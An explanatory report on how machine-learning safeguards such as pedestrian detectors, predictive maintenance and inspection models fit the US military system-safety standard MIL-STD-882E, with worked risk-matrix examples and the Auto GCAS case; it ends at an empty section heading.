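# Using AI to Mitigate Hazards in Military Systems

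## Hazards, mitigations and risk in military system safety

System safety is the branch of engineering concerned with finding ways a machine could accidentally kill, injure or destroy, and changing the machine or how people use it to make such accidents less likely or less severe. Engineers call these changes mitigations. Examples include an interlock on a missile launcher and a rule against walking behind the launcher. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) has its own standard for this work. Some newer mitigations depend on machine learning, a kind of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

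A self-driving supply truck on a military base might use a camera and a program trained to detect people, and brake when the program detects someone in its path. This detector is meant to prevent accidents, but it will sometimes miss someone. People may be at more risk than without it if soldiers walk closer and officers allow higher speeds because they trust the brake. The detector will also sometimes make the truck brake when nobody is there, which is harmless in an empty yard but dangerous at the head of a convoy. Can safety engineers count the detector as a mitigation? If so, how much risk reduction may they claim for it, and how would anyone check the claim?

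Civilian robotaxis have already had both problems. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a crash in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked hard, hit the pedestrian anyway and stopped. Its software then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled the car over, ordinarily the cautious thing to do, with the pedestrian underneath. The paper also gives the San Francisco Fire Department's count of 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews, which can happen when a car immobilizes itself to avoid a crash. Nobody has definitively tied an injury to those incidents, but they were dangerous because crews lost time and attention.

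### From hazard to accepted risk

The US Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an unintended event that causes death, injury, illness, damage or environmental harm. For example, a truck moving among people on foot is a hazard, and the truck hitting one of them is a mishap. A mitigation eliminates the hazard or lowers the likelihood or severity of the mishap. Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have implemented and verified the mitigations.

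The standard defines software as safety-critical if it could contribute to a hazard in the two most severe categories or if engineers use it to mitigate such a hazard. Being a safeguard therefore does not exempt the detector from the requirements for safety-critical items.

The process has eight elements, starting with a written plan, and teams often return to earlier ones. The team looks for hazards in the hardware, software, human interfaces and operating environment, using records of past mishaps to help. It enters each hazard in a tracking log that both the government and the contractor can access. The team estimates the severity and likelihood of the possible mishap, lists candidate mitigations with the risk reduction it expects from each, and chooses among them. A mitigation's safety credit is the risk reduction that the analysis ultimately supports.

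The team must then verify that each chosen mitigation is in place and validate that it works, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. An official with the proper authority must accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. If mishap reports later show that the risk is higher than the team thought, an official must accept it again.

### How the matrix turns two estimates into one level

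Severity comes in four categories, and a mishap belongs to a category if it could produce any one of the results listed there.

| Severity category | Injury or illness | Environmental harm | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible, significant | $10 million or more |
| 2, Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible, significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
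| 3, Marginal | One or more lost work days | Reversible, moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4, Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Probability has six levels, from Frequent to Eliminated. The matrix pairs the two estimates and gives a risk level for each pair.

| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
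| B, Probable: 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D, Remote: 1 in a million to under 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, Improbable: under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F, Eliminated: cannot occur | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

The numerical ranges come from an appendix to the Department of Defense standard that is non-binding guidance. A program also has to choose the unit for its probabilities, such as the life of one vehicle, a flight hour, a missile firing or a mile driven. The same truck's risk can fall in different rows depending on whether it is measured per mile or per vehicle lifetime.

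Suppose, for illustration, that a truck without a detector has a 5 percent chance of killing someone during its service life. Death makes the severity Catastrophic, 5 percent is Probable, and the matrix gives High. If the truck is fitted with a detector that misses one person in twenty, and the brakes always work when the detector calls for them, the chance of a death falls to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400. That is twenty times lower, but the matrix still gives High because the probability has only moved from Probable to Occasional. To bring the risk down to Serious, the detector must miss fewer than one person in fifty. To bring it down to Medium, it must miss fewer than one in 50,000. Large improvements between those thresholds don't change the result, so a detector that misses one person in 100 and a detector that misses one in 10,000 both give Serious. No detector can bring a hazard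 that could kill someone down to Low, because the Catastrophic column has no Low cell.

The multiplication also rests on the optimistic assumption that misses are no more likely in dangerous conditions. Dusk or heavy rain may make people both harder to detect and more likely to accidentally step in front of a truck. The real risk reduction would then be smaller than the one calculated from the miss rate.

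### The order of precedence

The standard ranks mitigations in five groups, in order of decreasing effectiveness. A program should eliminate the hazard if it can and move down the list only where the better options are infeasible or do not reduce the risk enough. For the truck, the list might look like this:

1. **Eliminate the hazard through design selection.** Move the supplies by a conveyor that nobody can enter.
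2. **Reduce the risk through design alteration.** Build a lighter truck that cannot exceed walking pace.
3. **Add engineered features or devices.** Fit the detector and connect it to the brake.
4. **Provide warning devices.** Sound a horn, or alert a remote operator who can stop the truck.
5. **Use signage, procedures, training and protective equipment.** Paint lanes, issue reflective vests and teach soldiers to keep clear.

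Each step down is weaker mostly because it adds something that has to go right at the moment of danger. A conveyor that nobody can enter doesn't depend on any person or device reacting. A slow truck may still hit people, but its low speed reduces the risk every time. A detector has to register the person and trigger the brake, and the brake has to stop the truck in time. A horn needs the same sensing but then relies on a person, who may not hear it, may be distracted or may react too late. A rule gives no prompt, so the soldier has to remember it, even in bad conditions. Under the standard, programs should therefore avoid relying on the fifth group alone where the mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical, and training, warnings and protective equipment can never move a probability to Eliminated.

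A learned detector fits this ranking a little awkwardly, because the same software can belong to the third group when wired to the brake and the fourth when wired to an operator's alarm. The ranking is based on the type of mitigation, not its measured performance. A pressure-relief valve is plausibly more effective than a warning light, but a program would have to show that a neural network is more effective than an alert operator. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the standard does little to define specific mitigation strategies for each level of risk.

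### Software without a specification

Engineers usually build such a detector with supervised learning, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes. They gather images and label each one, for example as "pedestrian", to create the training data. They then run the images through a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the loss. When the loss is low enough, the engineers stop training and use the network on images it has never processed.

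No one writes down what a person looks like; the model's behavior depends on parameters learned from example images. The loss rarely reaches zero even on the training images, and zero loss there would not guarantee correct results on new ones. The National Academies compare a 5 percent error rate, which is excellent on a well-known image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety standards expect of some critical subsystems. The comparison is loose because the error rate is per image and engineers usually measure failure rates per hour of operation, but converting the units would not close a gap that large.

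*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report for the US Navy, points to a more basic problem than high error rates, which is that verification and validation both need a specification. Verification compares what a system does with its specification, and validation establishes that the specification captures what people wanted.

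An older safeguard has an explicit specification. For example, a laser rangefinder might control the brake under the rule "if anything comes within ten meters, brake within a tenth of a second". A tester can feed in distances and check whether the software follows the rule. Validation may still show that the rule is a bad one, because the truck will stop for every bush. For the learned detector, the corresponding rule is "brake for people", and the engineers chose machine learning because no one knows how to turn that rule into conditions on pixels. The training data and the loss function stand in for the specification, which is why Kroll and Berzins ask, "without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?" If no training image showed a person lying down and the truck drives over a casualty, it is unclear whether the software has a defect, because it has violated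 no written requirement and may have faithfully reproduced the pattern in its examples.

Engineers can and should still write a statistical requirement, such as that the detector shall miss no more than one person in 10,000, by day and night, in given kinds of terrain. This gives the safety analysis a number to work with. It doesn't fully replace the missing specification, though, because "person" and "terrain" are still defined in practice by whatever images someone collected, and a finite test set can only sample an open world. Kroll and Berzins see more promise in bounding the behavior from outside, so that anything the learned part does within the bounds is safe, but they warn that the assumptions behind such bounds are hard to validate. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), on the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, also does not rule out learned functions, and recommends different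 safety requirements for functions that engineers can specify and functions that they cannot.

MIL-STD-882E makes no such distinction. It requires deeper analysis and testing (a higher "level of rigor") the more control software has over a serious hazard, but several of the tasks it suggests, such as code walkthroughs, suit software whose logic a reviewer can read. In *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, Green (2023), speaking for himself and not for the Department of Defense, told a defense conference that the standard contained no guidance on AI. He quoted the cover letter of a January 2021 draft revision, which called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking."

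That revision has not replaced the standard. An amendment appeared in September 2023, but Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, says its purpose was to include civilian harm and does not list the risk tables among the changes. A year later, DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A new revision would follow only if the group recommended it and a standards council approved. In May 2026, the Department of the Air Force's supplement *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026) still used the risk levels of MIL-STD-882E.

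### When the world stops resembling the data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. If they photographed everyone on a desert range in summer, snow, white camouflage, a new camera lens and a crawling soldier are all shifts. The network still produces an output for every image, without any software fault, but the outputs may be wrong more often.

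This makes the failure unfamiliar to safety engineers. A brake pad wears, and an inspector can measure the wear, but the detector's parameters stay the same after it passes its tests while the conditions around it change. The shift is also hard to detect from within the system. According to the National Academies, existing methods have difficulty determining whether the training data covers a new input well, partly because "covered" is hard to define when every image is far from every other in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. Many projects make this worse by training on data collected for another purpose. Engineers cannot find the gaps by inspecting the network either, because nobody yet understands its internals well enough.

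Kroll and Berzins claim that performance in real use is *necessarily* lower than the laboratory estimate. This is the right presumption for a safety analysis, though "necessarily" seems too strong, since a quiet depot could be easier than the test course. They ask how far performance falls, whether anyone can bound the fall, whether an adversary could cause it, and how long a test result stays valid as conditions move away from the data. In MIL-STD-882E terms, distribution shift is a causal factor, a mechanism that can trigger a hazard, and belongs in the tracking log with worn brakes and faulty wiring. Green includes it among the failure modes that designers should plan for, alongside causes that arise earlier, such as wrong labels and training sets that lack unusual scenes.

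### A part of the machine, or a tool for its designers

The truck's detector works inside the fielded system, but AI can also help the people who design it. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to automate parts of a hazard analysis while people oversee the critical steps. They hope to save labor and depend less on scarce experts.

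This distinction is easy to confuse with the one that *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications* (2020) draws between using machine learning to improve safety and the safety of machine learning itself. The paper covers almost exclusively the former. The two cannot be separated for an AI mitigation, because the detector protects people only as far as it is dependable.

The detector and the analyst's tool fail differently. When the detector misses a pedestrian, other safeguards have perhaps a second to act. When a language model leaves a hazard out of an analysis, the omission can go unnoticed for months. A reviewer may still catch it, but if no one does, no one designs a mitigation for that hazard. The Department of Defense has begun to write rules for a related use, AI-assisted software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*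 describes an instruction, in force since September 8, 2026, that treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires human approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Such code may well end up in the truck, but it is ordinary code that a reviewer can read line by line and test against a written requirement.

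## Ways machine learning can reduce a hazard

Machine learning can reduce hazards in or around a military machine by intervening automatically, warning a person, predicting that a part will fail, inspecting a part or munition, or helping to identify the people near a target. These methods act at different times before a mishap. An automatic brake acts in the last second, so nobody has time to check a doubtful command. An X-ray inspection may take place months before anyone loads the shell, which gives an inspector time to check a doubtful image.

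| Job | Input | Output | What happens next | Place in the order of precedence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene | Camera images from a driverless truck | "Person in path" | The truck brakes | Third group (engineered feature) |
| Warn | The same images | An alarm | A remote operator brakes | Fourth group (warning device) |
| Predict a failure | Vibration and temperature readings from a gearbox | Chance of failure in the next 50 flying hours | A mechanic replaces the gearbox | Fourth if an alert grounds the aircraft, fifth (procedures) if it only changes a schedule |
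| Inspect | X-ray image of an artillery shell | "Crack" or "no crack" | Someone or something removes the shell | Third if a gate rejects it automatically, fifth if an inspector does |
| Identify people | Surveillance video of a target area | "Probable civilians" | The weapon does not fire | Third if the software locks the weapon, fourth if a commander decides |

The placements are interpretations of MIL-STD-882E.

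### Automatic intervention

The truck's detector is meant to stop the truck before it hits a person who steps into the road. If it misses the person, the truck drives on as though it had no detector. If it acts late, the truck may still hit them, but at a lower speed. It can also stop the truck unnecessarily.

Engineers can usually reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other. At 30 kilometers per hour, a truck covers about 8 meters each second and, braking at 5 meters per second squared, needs about 7 meters to stop. Suppose its camera takes ten images a second, and a shadow sometimes looks like a person in one of them. Requiring a detection in five images in a row would remove many of the false stops, but it would also delay every real stop by almost half a second, adding more than 3 meters to the stopping distance.

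A milder response than an emergency stop can ease the tradeoff between false alarms and missed detections. The National Academies give the example of a vehicle whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 meters ahead. The vehicle should slow down and move closer, where the system may recognize the object. Slowing down is less disruptive than an emergency stop if the object is only a shadow, and it gives the detector more time if the object is a person.

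The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does the same kind of job with conventional software instead of machine learning. Shapiro describes the steps in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's *Airman* magazine. The system predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares it with an onboard digital terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system prompts the pilot to turn away. If the pilot does nothing, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity and then hands control back.

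Shapiro describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet, and he was less than four seconds from death when it recovered. Popular Science reports two similar rescues over Nevada, in which the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. A jet in a steep, fast dive needs a lot of room to pull out, so a fixed alarm height would be too low for it and far too high for a jet flying level through a valley.

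The Air Force's most recent dated count, from 2022, is 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved by the system, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, also gives 12 F-16s and adds that 13 pilots survived. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The undated pages probably give lower totals because they are older.

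Counting "saves" requires judging what would otherwise have happened. That is unusually easy here, because an investigator can watch the cockpit recording of an unconscious pilot in a dive. Shapiro reports that the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of the F-16 fleet. Lockheed Martin's count of pilots saved already exceeds 10.

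The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the program for a time because of a flawed analysis of accidents. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study had counted accidents without accounting for flying hours. Once he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, while mechanical failure and combat caused fewer. A safety team deciding whether to fit its trucks with a detector needs a similar rate, such as how often people step in front of trucks per thousand hours of driving.

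### Warning a person

A warning can prevent the same accidents as an automatic brake, but only if the operator responds to it. If the system fails to give a warning, the operator must notice the danger unaided, and a late warning may leave too little time to respond. A false warning does less immediate harm than a false stop because the operator can ignore it, but operators who learn to ignore alarms may also ignore real ones.

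The US Navy's experience with the F/A-18 shows that relying on a pilot to act on a warning can be dangerous. Its Super Hornets already have a system that warns pilots of approaching terrain and gives them guidance, but the pilot has to fly the recovery. According to the Navy's budget request for fiscal year 2026, quoted in The Aviationist, Auto GCAS "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps over the past two decades." A pilot who blacks out under high g is incapacitated for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover, so an alarm cannot help if the aircraft is four seconds from the ground.

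In November 2025 the Navy sought suppliers for software that would turn the warning into an automatic recovery. *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, reported that month that the plan also covered the Marine Corps' older Hornets and the Canadian and Australian fleets. Making the recovery automatic moves the safeguard from the fourth group of the order of precedence to the third.

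A warning may well reduce risk more than automatic braking if the model is often wrong and the remote operator usually has time to look. The operator may know that the "person" the model detected is a scarecrow at a training range, or that the truck is under fire and must keep moving.

### Predicting failure before use

A cracked bearing in a helicopter gearbox is a hazard, and predictive maintenance aims to remove the gearbox before the bearing fails in flight. A model might use vibration, temperature and past repair records to estimate when the part will fail. A mechanic then has to see the estimate, trust it, have a spare part and do the work. If the model misses the crack or flags it after takeoff, the gearbox may fail in the air. If it flags a sound gearbox, replacing it wastes money and introduces a small chance of fitting the new one badly.

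The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), published that December, collects what the military services said they had gained from predictive maintenance:

- **Army helicopters.** The Army said that it had avoided four serious accidents. In one incident, sensors on an AH-64 Apache picked up a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within a few hours. An Army commander said the early detection may have saved two people and the aircraft.
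- **Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters.** Mechanics replaced contaminated or cracked bearings and other faulty parts, and so avoided an estimated 29 emergency landings.
- **Navy F/A-18s and related jets.** Physiological episodes, in which a pilot's performance drops because of low oxygen, lost cabin pressure or similar causes, rose from 13 in fiscal year 2010 to 165 in 2017. The Navy introduced a predictive tool in 2019 and said that episodes then fell by about 80 percent.
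- **A Marine Corps truck.** Monitoring equipment revealed a fault serious enough for a dashboard warning light, which had failed to come on.

These results come from machines in service, but they are weaker evidence than the record of Auto GCAS. Finding a fault in a gearbox after removing it does not show when the gearbox would have failed, or whether the crew would have landed safely. The Navy's 80 percent reduction compares the years before and after the tool was introduced, so it would also include the effect of any other improvement over the same period. If the Navy measured from the peak of 165 episodes a year, about 33 a year remained, still more than twice the number in 2010.

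The predictive maintenance successes that GAO reported are not evidence for machine learning specifically, because GAO did not separate those that came from learned models from those that came from a good sensor and a well-chosen alert threshold. GAO defines predictive maintenance as any use of condition monitoring or historical data to anticipate repairs, and notes that it does not always need AI. For example, a sensor that sets off an alert above a fixed temperature would qualify.

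The services were also using the predictions cautiously in 2022. The Army had equipped every Apache and Black Hawk with the technology, but some of its officials still considered it somewhat experimental. The Army, Navy and Marine Corps did not regularly use predictions to replace parts or put off scheduled maintenance on any of their aircraft. The Navy had tested how a crew responded to the prompts on only one ship, the USS *Mason*.

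If mechanics keep to the old maintenance schedule and use the predictions as an extra check, a missed fault leaves the crew at about the same risk as before. But if a program lengthens maintenance intervals because it trusts the predictions, the same missed fault can leave a bad part in the aircraft for longer. GAO reports that the Navy used "predictive maintenance principles" to adjust maintenance intervals for H-1 parts, including main rotor gearboxes, and avoided an estimated $100 million in costs over five fiscal years. Those savings suggest that the intervals became longer. The longer intervals may be justified, but they would need their own safety analysis because the predictions would be replacing a safeguard.

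Reported accuracy can mislead because it may not account for missed faults. GAO mentions an airline that claims its maintenance prompts are valid more than 95 percent of the time. Fewer than one prompt in 20 would then be a false alarm, but the figure does not measure how many failing parts produced no prompt. A model that flagged only the ten most obvious faults in a fleet and missed ninety others could still score 100 percent on this measure.

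GAO made 16 recommendations on predictive maintenance in 2022 and had closed nine as implemented by January 2026. By then, all four services it reviewed had put an organization in charge of the work. Six of the seven open recommendations ask the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force to set measurable goals and monitor results, and the seventh asks for a Marine Corps implementation plan. The Army expected its first formal programs in fiscal year 2027. The Navy has met the recommendations on metrics and monitoring for its own systems. The measures GAO lists, such as maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures, track upkeep and reliability, but a safety engineer would also want to know how many parts failed without a maintenance prompt.

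### Inspecting parts and munitions

An artillery shell with a crack in its explosive filling may detonate inside the gun when the crew fires it. An inspection model could mark possible cracks in an X-ray image of each shell, and a gate or an inspector would then remove the marked shells before they reach the gun crew. The inspection fails if the model misses a crack or reports it after the shell has shipped. A false mark wastes one good shell, which is usually a minor loss, but a model that rejected half of the stock could leave a unit short of ammunition.

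Inspecting shells for cracks suits machine learning in some ways. The camera, lighting and position of the shell can stay the same, and an inspector has time to look again. Engineers can also measure the miss rate directly by cutting open a sample of the shells that passed and counting the cracks.

Bad shells are rare, so a model can be highly accurate without detecting any of them. If one in 1,000 has a crack, software that passes every shell is right 99.9 percent of the time. The National Academies note that learned models tend to favor common cases and make more mistakes on uncommon ones. They also describe a model for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. An inspection model could make the same kind of mistake if most of the cracked shells in its training data came from one factory and it learned to recognize that factory's casing. It would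 pass a test on shells from the same sources but miss a crack in a shell made elsewhere.

Simple measurements don't need any of this. A scale can find an underweight shell and a gauge can find one that is too wide.

### Recognizing friendly forces and civilians

The last use is to keep a weapon from hitting the wrong people. The hazard is a crew about to fire with wrong or incomplete information about who is there, and the mishap is the death of a civilian or a friendly soldier. System safety has traditionally dealt with accidents rather than attacks, but the 2023 amendment to MIL-STD-882E was meant to extend it to civilian harm. A model might search surveillance video for signs of civilians and alert the commander, who could wait, choose another weapon or call off the attack.

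Larry Lewis has worked on this at the research organization CNA (Center for Naval Analyses). In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) observe that the debate over AI in war has mostly been about preventing indiscriminate uses, and ask instead how AI could protect civilians. Their starting point resembles ordinary hazard analysis. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents over 20 years that found at least one of 12 pathways to harm in every incident. AI could then address particular pathways.

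One proposal is to give attack planners more information about civilians' "patterns of life", such as when a market fills up. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) mentions this idea alongside the mistaken US strike in Kabul in August 2021. The Air Force's inspector general concluded that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the strike. This limits what software can do, since no model can reliably find a person the camera did not capture clearly.

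These are proposals, and the incident count measures the problem rather than the benefit of any AI tool. CNA (2022) calls them "potential applications" of existing techniques, many already used on other problems, and says that no solution will eliminate civilian harm. Lewis's later work takes a broader, data-based approach. *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas* (Morais Figueiredo and Lewis, 2025) sets out practical steps for states that want to implement an international declaration on explosive weapons in towns and cities.

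Software that tells friend from foe can also err in two ways, but here the harm from a false alarm is easier to see. If the software marks an incoming missile as friendly, a ship may not defend itself. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, names friend-or-foe identification as a possible use of AI. In a scenario about a ship defending itself, it links problems with training data to two opposite hazards, a hostile attack getting through and an attack on someone who is not hostile. The project is a paper analysis, not a trial.

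Designers can limit the damage from missed detections by letting "probable civilians" stop an attack but never letting "no civilians detected" authorize one. A miss then leaves the commander with the same information as before. However, this protection depends partly on how the commander reacts, because seeing an empty screen may make them more confident even if the rules treat it as meaningless.

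### When learning is worth the trouble

Auto GCAS can work without machine learning because its engineers could specify what it should detect. The ground doesn't move, so a map can store its height, and the system can use the laws of motion to predict the aircraft's path a few seconds ahead. The aircraft therefore already has the data needed to check whether its path meets the ground. The system's limitations are also fairly easy to identify. For example, it cannot avoid an obstacle missing from the map, so engineers can check how complete and recent the map is.

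Machine learning is useful for detecting hazards that no exact rule can define, such as a person in a vehicle's path, and faults that appear only as a faint pattern across many sensors. However, a learned perception system, in the National Academies' words, "will never be perfect", and the situations in which it fails are harder to list than those of a rule-based system.

Simpler safeguards are worth considering before a learned model. A fence with a gate that cuts a truck's power when opened removes the need to recognize people inside a depot. A bumper switch stops a truck moving at walking pace when it touches anything. Railroads use trackside sensors to measure the temperature of wheels and bearings as trains pass, and a fixed temperature limit may be enough to catch a hot bearing. To justify its use, a learned model has to detect something useful that these devices cannot, or distinguish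 dangerous conditions from harmless ones well enough to avoid constant false alarms.

### When the safeguard causes the accident

If the detector makes the lead truck of a convoy brake for drifting smoke during an ambush, the trucks behind it have to stop too, and everyone becomes an easier target. This is a new hazard created by the detector, and the safety team should enter it in the hazard log with its own severity and probability.

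Whether the detector reduces the overall risk depends on both kinds of event. A demand is an occasion on which a mitigation must act to prevent a mishap. The detector saves more lives than it costs if

d × (1 − m) × k > f × h

where d is the number of demands per hour, m is the share of them that the detector misses, k is the chance that someone would have died without the stop, f is the number of false stops per hour and h is the chance that a false stop kills someone. For simplicity, this assumes that every correct stop comes in time and that each accident would kill one person.

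A detector that stops a truck when someone steps in front of it can save lives in one setting and cause more deaths than it prevents in another, even with the same error rates. In a hypothetical example, people in a depot step in front of trucks 100 times in 100,000 hours of driving, and half of those events would be fatal without the detector. It catches 95 percent of them, which saves about 47 lives. It also makes 1,000 false stops, and if one in 10,000 is fatal, they cause an average of 0.1 deaths. When the same trucks drive in convoys on dangerous roads, people step in front of them only 10 times in 100,000 hours, so the detector saves about 5 lives. False stops are more dangerous there, and if one in 100 leads to a death, the 1,000 false stops cause about 10 deaths.

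The designers of Auto GCAS ranked avoiding this problem above the system's main purpose. According to Shapiro, the requirements in order of priority are to do no harm, to not interfere, and to prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains why avoiding a nuisance warning takes priority over recovering the aircraft. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, during an attack or in close formation, and a sudden climb at the wrong moment could expose them to enemy fire or a collision. The system therefore waits until the last moment to act, and the pilot can override it. A study of similar systems for light aircraft, sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also recommends that regulators limit both unsafe behavior and nuisance activations.

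An override that switches off the truck's pedestrian detector would help in an ambush, but it could also fail. The crew may not reach the switch in time, or may leave the detector off when they return to a crowded depot. An automatic "convoy mode" would have to detect that the truck is in danger, which might require another learned model. A program could instead let the truck slow down in a convoy without stopping, and accept that it will protect pedestrians less well there. In that case the detector's miss rate and the harm done by false stops would differ between the two settings, and a single figure for its risk reduction would be wrong for both.

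## How much risk reduction the US military standard can credit to an AI mitigation

MIL-STD-882E gives no figure for how much risk reduction a military program may claim for software. For a brake or a relief valve, engineers can estimate how often the part fails and enter the result in the risk matrix. For software, they grade how much control it has over a hazard, then use that grade and the severity of the mishap to look up how much analysis and testing they must do. That work produces evidence for the claimed risk reduction, but the standard has no rule for converting the evidence into a probability.

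The Department of Defense says in the standard that determining the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best." Most software is specific to one application, so it lacks the service record that a brake model may have from years of use in other vehicles.

### How much control the software has

Engineers first give each software function a control category from 1 to 5. The category definitions don't mention AI, so the truck examples below are interpretations.

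| Software control category | What the software does | Example on the supply truck |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls hardware when nothing else can detect a problem and safely step in | Only the detector can stop the truck in time |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware while independent safety mechanisms have time to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | An alarm tells a remote operator to brake now |
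| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | The detector clears the truck to move off, but an operator must confirm, and a laser rangefinder and a bumper switch can each stop it |
| 4, Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | A map shows a dispatcher which roads are usually crowded |
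| 5, No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that matters for safety | A program counts pallets |

The category depends on the system around the software, not on how well the software performs, so even an excellent detector is in category 1 if nothing else can stop the truck.

### How much work each category demands

The software safety criticality matrix combines the control category with the severity of the mishap to give a software criticality index, where 1 requires the most scrutiny.

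| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, which is the depth of analysis and testing the program must complete. It also sets the risk level the program must record if it leaves that work unfinished.

| Criticality index | Required analysis | Required testing | Risk level if the work is incomplete |
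|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium |
| 4 | None | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | None | None | None, because the software has no bearing on safety |

If a program skips part of the work required at index 1, it has to record the software's contribution to system risk as High, even if the detector did well in trials. The program manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept a High risk.

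The safety engineers and software developers review the results of the work, judge how confident they are in each function, and use that judgment in the hazard analysis. Completing the work therefore doesn't automatically justify a lower risk level, and two competent teams could claim different amounts of safety credit from the same test reports.

### A stop, a warning and a display

Suppose the same detector could serve as an automatic stop, an urgent warning or an advisory display on a truck that might kill someone.

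If nobody could brake in the second or so that remains, the automatic stop belongs in category 1 and its index is 1. Fitting a separate device that has time to stop the truck would move the detector to category 2, but its index would still be 1 because both categories have that index in the Catastrophic column.

The warning belongs in category 2, which includes displays that require an operator to carry out a set action immediately. Its index is also 1 when someone could die, so replacing the automatic brake with an alarm saves no analysis in that case. If the mishap could be no worse than Critical, the replacement would change the index from 1 to 2 and reduce the analysis required.

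A May 2026 Department of the Air Force supplement for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test center, also limits the credit for safeguards that rely on people. It puts the human error rate for safety-critical tasks at between one in 1,000 and one in 10, so a program that relies on human action as a major mitigation cannot claim a mishap probability lower than level C. If level C means the same there as in MIL-STD-882E, the risk from a hazard that could kill someone stays High however good the alarm is. Those instructions set no similar limit for learned software.

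An advisory display seems to belong in category 4, which gives an index of 3. But that category covers "safety-related" information, a term that MIL-STD-882E elsewhere reserves for Marginal and Negligible mishaps, even though the matrix has a cell for category 4 and Catastrophic. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) holds that software providing safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard must be placed in category 3 or a more demanding one. On this stricter reading, a screen showing who is near the truck right now is not advisory, though the map of usually crowded roads may still be.

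A program also can't put a display in category 4 and claim that it prevents half of all collisions. Category 4 is only for displays that nobody has to act on to avoid a mishap. The claim implies that people do depend on the display, so it belongs in a more demanding category.

### The Navy's advice to give AI less control

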